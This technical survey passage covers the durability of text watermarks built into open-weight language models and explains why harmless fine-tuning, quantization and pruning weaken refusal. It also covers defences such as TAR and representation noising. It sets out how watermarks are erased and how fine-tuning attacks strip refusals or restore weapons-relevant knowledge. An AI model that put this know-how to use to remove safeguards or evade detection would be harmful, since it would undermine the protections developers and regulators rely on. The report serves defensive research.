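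Another watermark in the comparison is called Unremovable, after a theorem covered in the later discussion of proofs. It gives the output layer an extra part that adds secret noise to the scores of individual tokens. It scored 0.93 after an equal merge but only 0.24 after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text. A more basic weakness is that users can switch it off, because leading open-weight models don't normally have the part it uses.

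### Why ordinary text is enough to erase the mark

Text watermarks don't survive fine-tuning on ordinary text because they affect almost every token, whereas ordinary data hardly ever contradict a secret trigger. The watermark makes the model favour "green" tokens, but only about a quarter of the tokens in human writing are green, so each batch of ordinary text trains the model to stop favouring them. A user can therefore remove the watermark without knowing the key or even that a watermark exists.

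Xue and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning a watermarked Llama 3 8B on different kinds of text. Ordinary text made the watermark collapse, while text that already carried the watermark preserved it. Text generated with the watermark's preferences reversed, so that most of its tokens were red, also greatly weakened it. All of these runs changed the weights, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, and the watermark's survival depends on whether the new text agrees with its pattern.

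After 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on maths problems, the distilled watermark still scored 0.99, but Gloaguen and colleagues measured that score on news articles, which the fine-tuning hadn't covered. When the fully fine-tuned models answered maths questions, none of the watermarks survived. People who fine-tune a model for mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics, so the score on maths answers is the one that matters in practice. A company would have the same problem if it checked its watermark on general prose while its customers used specialised versions.

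Some of the weakness in mathematics may come from the subject itself, because a calculation leaves the model fewer choices of wording than a news story does. Fine-tuning that makes the model more confident in its answers reduces those choices further.

### Does more training on marked text help?

If a model forgets the watermark because its watermark training was too short, longer training might help. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. They trained one version from random weights to learn the red-green watermark over about 9 billion tokens, so it never saw an unmarked target before release. For another, they added the watermark to an existing model, again using about 9 billion tokens. The standard method used about 40 million.

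All three versions were almost perfectly detectable at first. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell to 0.47 for the standard version, 0.57 for the one trained from scratch and 0.63 for the one with long additional training. The differences were larger after fine-tuning on mathematics, with rates of 0.48, 0.91 and 0.81, again measured on general text. The researchers suspect that a model that has only ever produced marked text will keep marking text on other subjects after fine-tuning on a single subject.

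The benefit has a limit. In another experiment on GPT-2, a watermark distilled on about 1.4 billion tokens was more durable than the standard one, but further training didn't improve it and sometimes made it up to 10 percentage points worse. It is also unclear what the results imply for a modern model, because GPT-2 was an easier case to begin with. After 500 steps on web text, even the standard watermark still scored 0.87 on GPT-2 at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 0.35 on Llama 2.

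The same team tried an approach on Llama 2 that needed less compute. They identified the weights through which fine-tuning had erased the watermark, then distilled the watermark again by training only the other weights. After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, the new version scored 0.34, almost the same as the ordinary version.

### Rehearsing a merge during training

More than 40,000 merged models are available on Hugging Face, according to Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. Users often merge two specialised versions to combine their skills, or merge a specialised version with its parent to recover abilities that fine-tuning has weakened. Scharff and colleagues' method, *merge-adversarial training*, includes a simulated merge in every step of watermark distillation:

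1. The original model, θ₀, predicts the next token at each point in a training text. The software applies the green bonus to the 100 likeliest candidates, and the result is the target.
2. The software picks a random share, α, between 0.1 and 1. It makes a temporary merge of the model being trained, θ, with the original: θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.
3. It calculates the KL loss between the target and the predictions of the *merged* model.
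4. It works out how to change θ so that this loss falls, updates θ and discards the merge.

The merged weights are a fraction α of the way from the original model's weights to the trained model's. With α at 0.25, the watermark has to appear when only a quarter of the change remains. With α at 1, the loss also penalises a watermark stronger than the target. Training should therefore favour changes that produce the watermark at low α and then level off as α rises. TAR, a method discussed later for protecting safeguards, also simulates the modification it is meant to resist.

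The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Before any merging, the detector caught 98.0% of English texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.7% for ordinary distillation. On MMLU, a broad exam, the two watermarked models scored 67.6% and 67.5%, and the unmarked original scored 68.8%. The new method therefore didn't start with a stronger watermark or a noticeably less capable model than ordinary distillation did.

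They then fine-tuned each marked model separately on mathematics and on German, and merged the two resulting models in equal parts using SLERP, which averages two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

| Text tested after the merge | Ordinary distillation | Merge-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% |
| German | 22% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 8% | 53% |

Across the SLERP tests, detection improved by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. In the German test, the merged model was easier to detect than either of the specialists it combined, which scored 17% and 40%. Both specialists still had some of the watermark, and averaging may have cancelled part of the separate damage to each.

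Merge-adversarial training also worked for two other distilled watermarks, which use secret random numbers instead of green lists to steer token choice. Without the training, an equal SLERP merge with the unmarked model reduced their detection rates from nearly 90% to about 7% and 2%, but with it the rates after the merge were about 88% and 87%. The researchers reused the Llama settings on Qwen 2.5 3B, where the gain was smaller and detection after an equal merge rose from 27% to 45%. The same merge on Llama reduced GaussMark's detection rate from about 89% to 34%, and nobody has yet adapted merge-adversarial training to GaussMark.

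Scharff and colleagues also looked for a way to test other watermarks with little compute. Merging the marked model with its unmarked original needs no fine-tuning, and under SLERP it was a harsher test than a more realistic chain of merges in 93% of their comparisons. But this shortcut fails for TIES, a method that keeps the largest changes to the weights and drops the rest. Under TIES, the merge-trained model scored 90% on English text in the supposedly harsher test but 42% in the realistic chain, so a developer who relied on the shortcut would have been badly misled.

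Training against merges does little to protect the watermark from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the detector caught 96% to 99% of the merge-trained model's output, depending on the language or subject. After a single round of fine-tuning on mathematics, German or French, it caught 17% to 54%, compared with 14% to 52% for the ordinary watermark. The method helps most when a user merges models that still have some of the signal, and fine-tuning may already have removed most of that signal.

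### Training against fine-tuning

Scharff and colleagues cite PRO, which Xue and colleagues introduced in October 2025, as a way to make watermarks durable against fine-tuning. The first of its two parts replaces the fixed green lists with a small neural network that gives every possible next token a preference score based on the preceding text. The developer trains this network together with the language model so that the pattern is easy for the model to learn. The detector then uses the trained network to score a text.

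Second, PRO simulates a step of hostile fine-tuning. The developer prepares text with the watermark's preferences reversed and trains the model to minimise

L_mark(θ) + β [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − εg) ]

L_mark is the error in reproducing the watermark, and L_anti is the error on the reversed text. The vector g is the gradient of L_anti, scaled to length 1, and ε is the size of the simulated step. The bracket therefore measures how much the model would learn from one step of training on the reversed text. Keeping that quantity small makes the watermark slower to unlearn. The weight β sets how much this matters compared with learning the watermark.

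The table shows how full fine-tuning on maths problems affected Llama 3 8B. The figures are again true positive rates at a 5% false positive rate.

| Fine-tuning steps | Ordinary distillation | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 600 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 1,500 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

PRO's watermark was about as weak after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning as the ordinary one was after 600, so it lasted roughly two and a half times as long. Its advantage was a little smaller on programming data, where PRO scored 0.39 after 1,500 steps and the ordinary watermark scored 0.26. At a stricter false positive rate of 1%, PRO's detection rate after 1,500 steps on the Alpaca instructions was only 17%. Xue and colleagues mainly tested the watermark on continuations of web text, so it may well be weaker still on maths answers.

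PRO did better with merging, scoring 0.57 after an equal merge with the unmarked model, compared with 0.30 for ordinary distillation. It also produced more natural text than the competing watermarks in the same tests. But unlike the red-green count, its detector has no simple formula for the false positive rate, so the developer has to set the threshold by testing unmarked texts. The detector wrongly attributed between 0.6% and 1.1% of texts from four other language models to the marked Llama.

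Another approach is to strengthen the watermark before anyone modifies the model. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with a weak GaussMark watermark and strengthens it by reinforcement learning. Training rewards the model for writing passages with a larger GaussMark statistic, while a second term in the training objective keeps it good at predicting human text. At a 1% false positive rate, this raised the detection rate on Llama 2 7B from 0.71 to 0.98 with almost no change in the measured quality of the text.

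After 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text, MarkTune still had substantial detection power, unlike GaussMark and the distilled red-green watermark. But its signal faded at a similar rate to theirs, and it lasted longer mainly because it started out stronger. The researchers tested only LoRA, which had done much less damage than full fine-tuning in the Llama 2 experiments.

*OpenStamp* (August 2026) reports a similar outcome for a newer scheme. Its tests ran for up to 2,500 LoRA steps on web text, about 60 million tokens, and measured detection at a 1% false positive rate. On Llama 2, OpenStamp remained easier to detect than GaussMark, Unremovable and the distilled red-green watermark, but all four weakened. In these newer results, no text watermark was nearly as durable as the best ownership marks.

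Users can also weaken the watermark by editing the text instead of the weights. Zhao and colleagues had another model lightly paraphrase passages from the watermarked Llama 2, which reduced detection from 0.71 to 0.24 for GaussMark and from 0.98 to 0.84 for MarkTune. Heavier paraphrasing reduced detection for MarkTune to 0.27. A detector that finds no watermark therefore provides little evidence that a person wrote the text.

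### What European law asks for

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover this duty. The transparency obligations apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply.

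The legal duty falls on the provider of an AI *system*, such as a chatbot, while an open-weight release may consist only of a model. A company that builds a chatbot from downloaded weights will normally be the provider of that system. It controls how the chatbot picks tokens, so it can add an ordinary sampling watermark after fine-tuning instead of relying on one the original developer built into the weights. Built-in watermarks matter more when people run the model privately or ignore the rules.

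The Code's drafters recognised that text is difficult to mark. According to a summary of an earlier draft on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, they expected model providers to build in machine-readable marking. Where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, providers could instead keep records to check later whether a text came from their system. Such records work for a hosted service, but the developer of an open-weight model never sees the text other people generate on their own computers.

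## Why does harmless fine-tuning weaken refusal?

Fine-tuning on harmless text, such as recipes or meeting summaries, often makes a model refuse less, sometimes within a few dozen steps. This is harder to explain than the erosion of a text watermark, which happens because ordinary text lacks the watermark's pattern. Recipes and meeting summaries contain no harmful requests, so training on them doesn't directly teach a model to answer such requests.

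### The original result and later measurements

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B. They used Alpaca, a similar instruction dataset called Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions and answers about images. They gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst grade.

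| Model and data | Before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, so careless training doesn't explain the result. Larger updates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal further, but extra passes through the data didn't necessarily.

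Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on samples from Alpaca. The shorter run used only 100 examples and took 25 steps with full fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama answered 6.2% of harmful requests and scored 68.6% on the MMLU exam, while Qwen answered 7.3% and scored 74.3%.

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered: 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
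|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The worst figures in the table need some discounting, because the fully fine-tuned Llama lost a fifth of its exam score after 100 examples and was barely better than guessing after 5,000. Under TamperBench's limit of a 10% loss, neither run would count. Two other results are harder to dismiss. Qwen lost only 6% of its score in the 100-example run and still answered 64% of the harmful requests, and Llama lost 5% in the longer LoRA run and answered 45%.

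The full fine-tuning runs also used harsher settings than the Llama 2 runs of 2023. The learning rate, which scales each update, was two and a half times as high, and the batches contained 20 examples instead of 128. These differences probably account for some of the increase.

Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusal. Guo and colleagues made two versions of Llama with additional refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Neither answered any of the test requests at first. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the first answered 86% of them and the second answered 60%.

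Tests that use only undisguised harmful requests can miss much of the damage to refusal. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three models with LoRA on about 16,700 reasoning problems and everyday dialogues. Llama 2's average harmfulness grade, out of 5, rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on undisguised requests and from 1.01 to 4.29 on disguised ones. A company that checks its customised chatbot with a few obvious questions could therefore conclude that the chatbot's refusals are mostly intact even though they are easy to get around.

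### The first few words of an answer

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow alignment. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In harmful answers, the probabilities it gave each token differed sharply from those of the version before safety training over the first few tokens, and much less after that.

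When the version of the model without safety training was made to start its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from pretraining how a text that starts with "I cannot" usually continues, so safety training could get good results just by making that opening more likely. Standard methods do little to train the model beyond its opening words. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after a different opening.

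If this account is right, refusal should fail as soon as fine-tuning disturbs the opening words of the model's responses, and survive if training leaves them unchanged. In Llama 2, the damage came early. The model answered 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 22.1% after ten steps of training on dialogue summaries, and 25.5% after more than 600 steps. When it was trained to turn questions into database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

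To test whether protecting the openings helps, Qi and colleagues multiplied the training signal for each token by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ log[p_new / p_old])

Here σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and p_old and p_new are the token's probabilities under the original model and the one in training. The weight starts at 1 and falls as training makes the token more likely, and it falls faster when β is larger. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 in the second to fifth positions and 0.89 in later ones.

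| Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, protected openings | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

A weak constraint on every token didn't prevent the damage, and a strong one prevented it but ruined performance on the new task. This is good evidence that the openings matter in Llama 2. Ordinary training on the same three datasets did little damage to Gemma 1.1 7B, raising its rate only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. The researchers used a lower learning rate for Gemma, so the difference may not be due to the model itself.

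Refusal training can go deeper than this. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of safety training suppressed unsafe wording between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method.

### A direction in the model's activity

Another explanation looks inside the model. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Subtracting the average point for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction:

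r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), refusal in the chat models studied depends on a single direction in the model's activations. Fine-tuning could weaken refusal by rotating that direction, even if the user's data have nothing to do with harm.

Du and colleagues found that the direction does turn during harmless fine-tuning, most sharply during the first pass through the data. To test whether this matters, they added a penalty to the training objective:

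L = L_task + α Σ |r · x_new − r · x_old|

The sum covers the layers and the tokens of each training answer. Each term measures how far the model's activity, x, has moved along the original refusal direction. The table shows the average attack success rate over six sets of plain and disguised requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty early on |
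|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 61% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Qwen2 7B | 19% | 69% | 36% | 34% |

These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which tends to overstate harm, but comparing the columns is still useful. The penalty had almost no effect on what the models learned about reasoning, so it didn't work simply by stopping them from learning. But it left all three models, especially Llama 3, well short of their original safety, so movement along the refusal direction is probably only part of the cause.

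Describing refusal as a single direction may be a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model can't do. A method that holds one direction in place could miss changes in the others.

### Recognising harm without refusing

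Guo and colleagues propose that safety training works mostly by *routing*. A model learns to represent harmful subjects during pretraining, and safety training connects those representations to refusal. On this account, harmless fine-tuning disrupts that connection near the model's output but leaves its ability to recognize harm largely intact.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports the second half of that claim. It identifies separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. It also reports that even fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on their internal signal of harmfulness. Guo and colleagues found something similar after harmless fine-tuning. They converted the activity at each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. The scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but scores for compliant words rose earlier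 and ended up higher.

Their other evidence is less convincing. They copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, and this restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. But a model calculates its first word directly from that activity, so a figure close to 100% was almost inevitable.

They also measured how sensitive refusal is to changes in the weights. For a small change Δ,

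change in refusal behaviour ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher matrix, describes how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in each direction. After 100 harmless examples, the greatest sensitivity in one part of the final layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusal, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. This points to the output end of the network, but it may be partly a symptom. The researchers estimated F from the gradients of refusal answers, which are small when a model is almost certain to refuse and tend to grow once it isn't. Safety training had also made refusal about a hundred times *less* sensitive across most layers, and 25 steps were still enough to break it.

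The same experiments weaken an older explanation, that a few unusual examples cause the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. Guo's team used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. With one method, the three versions of Llama answered 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. With the other, they answered 62% to 71%, and one version answered more than it had after training on random examples. Careful selection can reduce the damage, but all three versions still answered more than half of the harmful requests with either method.

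The explanations based on openings, directions and routing are compatible, since a change in the late layers could rotate the refusal direction and show up first in the opening words. Under all three, fine-tuning would damage refusal quickly but leave most of the model's knowledge intact. They differ in what a user would have to protect: the probabilities of the first tokens, the activity along the refusal direction, or the layers that turn recognition of a harmful request into an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining.

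### Can refusal be restored?

If fine-tuning only breaks a connection, a small amount of training should repair it. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after the 100-example run, and that 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced the rate, from 86% to 35% in the version with 256 examples of extra refusal training and from 60% to 2% in the version with about 10,000.

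The opening phrase is weak evidence that the original safety training survived, since it also worked on the pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training. The recovery of refusal after training on ten examples is more persuasive. A stricter test would be to train a model that had never learned to refuse on the same examples, to see how much of the recovery is new learning.

Performance on MMLU was harder to restore, and the fully fine-tuned Llama models scored 28% to 33% after their refusals had returned. Training on ten examples is still easy for a user or a hosting provider that wants a safe model, but someone who downloaded the weights to get rid of refusal has no reason to do it.

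### Why the content and format of the data matter

Harmless datasets vary in how much damage they do. In the 2024 experiments on Llama 2, training on summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 23%, while training on maths problems raised it to only 3%. Qi and colleagues suggest that format is part of the reason. Llama 2 had learned to begin helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many task datasets go straight to the answer. The model assigns these unfamiliar openings a low probability, so the first updates to its predictions for the opening tokens are large. Refusals also begin with those tokens, so the updates may weaken them too. If so, a user could reduce the damage by rewriting the training answers in the model's usual style, though the experiments didn't test this.

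The content of harmless training data matters because some harmless requests look dangerous. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that harmless examples can do far more damage than ordinary data if the model would have refused to answer them before fine-tuning. Such examples train the model to answer where it used to refuse, and the change can extend to requests that really are harmful. This may be a particular problem for users in medicine or computer security, whose legitimate questions often mention poisons or attacks. A filter that removes only harmful content would leave these examples in their training data.

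### Refusal after quantization and pruning

Quantization barely affected the text watermarks built into Llama 2, but its effect on refusal depends much more on the method and the model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, 4- to 8-bit versions changed the refusal rate by less than three percentage points, as judged by another language model.

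Two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, were much less reliable. In seven of 11 cases, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while measured text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, so checking quality alone would not have revealed the drop. Refusal fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ in Llama 3.2 1B, and by 23 and 21 in the 3B version. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusal.

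Pruning results also vary. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed half the weights of Llama 2 7B and gave it harmful requests without the usual chat formatting. The original model answered 16% of them. The rate was 17% after pruning based on both the weights and the model's activity, but 60% after simply removing the smallest weights. In a separate test with normal chat formatting, no pruned version answered more than about 2%.

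| Change | Distilled watermark on Llama 2 7B | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | Detection stays at 98–99% | Almost no change to a 68-point loss, depending on model and method |
| Pruning half the weights | Detection stays at 98–100% | Llama 2 7B answers 17% or 60% of unformatted harmful requests, up from 16% |
| Full fine-tuning on ordinary data | Detection falls from 99% to 35% in 500 steps | Llama 3.1 8B answers 75% of harmful requests after 25 steps, up from 6% |

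Compression may affect the watermark less than refusal because the watermark's detector adds up evidence from 200 tokens, so changing a few has little effect. Refusal can depend on just a few tokens at the start of the response. Kadadekar's results fit this explanation: the models that lost the most refusals also tended to lose their stock opening phrases.

Results from compressed models fit the refusal-direction account less well. In every quantized model, including those whose refusals collapsed, the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original (1 means no change). In one of Chhabra and Khalili's pruned models, the similarity was only 0.35, yet the model answered 17% of the unformatted requests, almost the same share as before pruning. Chhabra and Khalili sometimes extracted the two directions from different layers and token positions, which may exaggerate the shift. Even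 so, a developer can't use the direction alone to decide whether a compressed model is still safe.

Removing whole layers also weakens safety. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Their safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, so a model that can't tell the two apart scores about 50%. Counting only the points above 50%, the pruned models kept 29% to 64% of their original scores. Some of the answers counted as unsafe may have been useless, because the test looked for refusal phrases and the pruned models had lost almost all their mathematical ability. Pruning can also improve safety when it targets unsafe behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), it raised the refusal rate on one test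 from 56% to 93%.

### Why refusal is more exposed than a trigger

A secret trigger can last because ordinary data almost never show the model a different answer to it, but refusal lacks this protection. Almost every example in an ordinary instruction dataset rewards the model for doing what someone asked, and few or none reward it for declining. If the model handles harmful and harmless requests partly through the same weights, learning to answer harmless ones will tend to make refusals less likely. In the formula given earlier for triggers, the dot product would then tend to be negative in nearly every batch.

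This contrast is inferred from separate experiments, not from a direct comparison. Wang's team provides the closest test, because their examples did the most harm when they rewarded an answer where a refusal was expected. But the pressure from ordinary data must often be weak, since they found that such data did only modest damage and hardly changed Gemma's refusals.

If the absence of refusals in the data is part of the problem, adding some should help. When Du and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into Llama 2's fine-tuning data, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 35%. The grade for plain harmful requests fell to 1.12 out of 5, close to its original level. For disguised requests, the grade fell from 4.49 to 2.12 on one set but rose slightly on another, from 4.29 to 4.46.

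## How does training try to make refusal hard to remove?

Someone who wants to remove refusal won't add refusals to the fine-tuning data, and extra refusal training before release doesn't stop them either. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on another 10,000 refusals and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful answers. The harmfulness of its answers, scored by a classifier from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to 0.75. The same attack raised the score only to 0.47 in the model without the extra refusal training.

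Defences designed for this problem train the model towards weights that work normally but are a poor starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues set out four requirements. An attack should need more training steps than the attacker can run, and this should hold even for harmful data the developer never saw. The model should keep its ordinary abilities, and users should still be able to train it on harmless tasks.

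### Rehearsing the attack during training

The most direct approach is to attack the model repeatedly while training it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_keep · L_keep(θ)

Here θ is the weights of the model the developer plans to release, and attack(θ) is the weights of a copy after adversarial fine-tuning. L_TR is a safety loss, which is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and E is the average over a set of practice attacks. L_keep rises if the unattacked model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or if its internal activity on that text moves away from its starting values. The two λs set the balance between safety and ability.

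Training starts from a model that already has a safeguard, which needn't be hard to remove. One outer step then goes as follows:

1. The software picks a practice attack and copies the current model.
2. It fine-tunes the copy on the attack's data for up to 64 steps.
3. At regular points in that run, it measures the copy's safety loss on a separate batch of data and calculates the gradient. The average of these gradients is g_TR.
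4. It measures L_keep for the original model on ordinary text and calculates that gradient, g_keep.
5. It updates the original, θ ← θ − η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_keep g_keep), and discards the copy.

Finding the exact gradient for the original would take too much computation, because it would have to account for how a small change to θ alters every step of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the copy's gradient directly to the original. Merge-adversarial training, the watermark method described earlier, avoids this problem because a merge is only a weighted average.

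The safety loss depends on the safeguard. For refusal, it is low when the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried making the copy as bad as possible at predicting dangerous text, but this disrupted only the first few steps of the practice attacks. Rewarding maximum uncertainty about the next token eventually disrupted all the steps.

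They tested the refusal version on the chat version of Llama 3 8B, after 100 outer steps. Each of five attacks made ten passes through 541 harmful conversations, or roughly 170 to 340 steps. The table shows how often the model complied with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that includes known tricks for getting past refusals, and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

| Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | Harmful requests answered before attack | After attack (average) |
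|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| With TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR's advantage after the attacks was about nine points. But TAR also made the model worse at conversation and twice as likely to answer harmful requests before anyone had attacked it, so developers have little reason to use it for refusal.

The stronger results concern knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, and ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject. Random guessing scores 25%. The last column shows results for RMU, an earlier unlearning method.

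| WMDP subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | RMU after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | about 70% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 57.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 44.6% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 39.9% |

The protection again substantially reduced the models' general ability. On the unrelated parts of MMLU, the protected models scored 55% to 58%, compared with about 68% for the original. TamperBench disqualifies an attacker who reduces a model's exam score by more than 10%, but TAR itself reduced the score by 15% to 18% before release.

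An early version of the paper claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the abstract that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025 claims only hundreds. An outside team had found that the results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to software that had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks used data orders that the model had already been trained against. With the error fixed, protection was consistent for 500 steps and variable after that. The body of the revised paper still mentions attacks of 5,000 steps, but its detailed list gives 500 for every attack on knowledge.

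TAR's protection also depends on which attacks the developer includes in training. When Tamirisa and colleagues added one two-stage attack to training, the model's average biology score after attacks of that type fell from 59% to 30%. All the attacks in training used full fine-tuning, and TAR didn't withstand the LoRA attacks in the test.

The method assumes that the attacker has the weights, uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning and stops after about 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, since that person could train an unprotected model instead. But an attacker could train for much longer than 500 steps and still spend far less than that, because Casper's team estimates that thousands of fine-tuning steps cost tens of dollars.

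The protected models could still be fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Training on economics texts raised their economics scores by four or five points and barely changed their WMDP scores. However, attacks that failed to restore the dangerous knowledge also damaged the models' general ability. A user whose data happened to include some restricted material could therefore end up with a poor model without knowing why.

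### Disrupting how the model represents harm

TAR lets training find whatever internal changes make the attacks fail. Other methods target the model's internal activity directly. They respond to evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model (summarised in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, 2026). An attacker then only has to remove the wrapper, which is much easier than teaching the model those abilities again.

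*Representation noising*, the method Rosati and colleagues introduced, tries to remove the underlying information. It minimises

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless and L_harmful are the model's errors in predicting harmless and harmful answers. Because L_harmful has a minus sign, training increases it. L_noise measures how far the activity produced by harmful text is from random noise. If that activity were noise, unrelated to the text, the later layers would have no information from which to build a harmful answer.

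Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary and protected versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, using updates of three sizes. The ordinary model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the protected model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Protection lowered the model's MMLU score from 46% to 45%, and the protected model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

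The protective training needed to change the early layers to work well. When the researchers kept layers 0 to 10 fixed during this training, the mildest attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.73. Fixing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. This fits the idea that shallow changes are easy to undo, since experiments by Guo's team suggest that harmless fine-tuning disrupts ordinary refusal mainly near the output.

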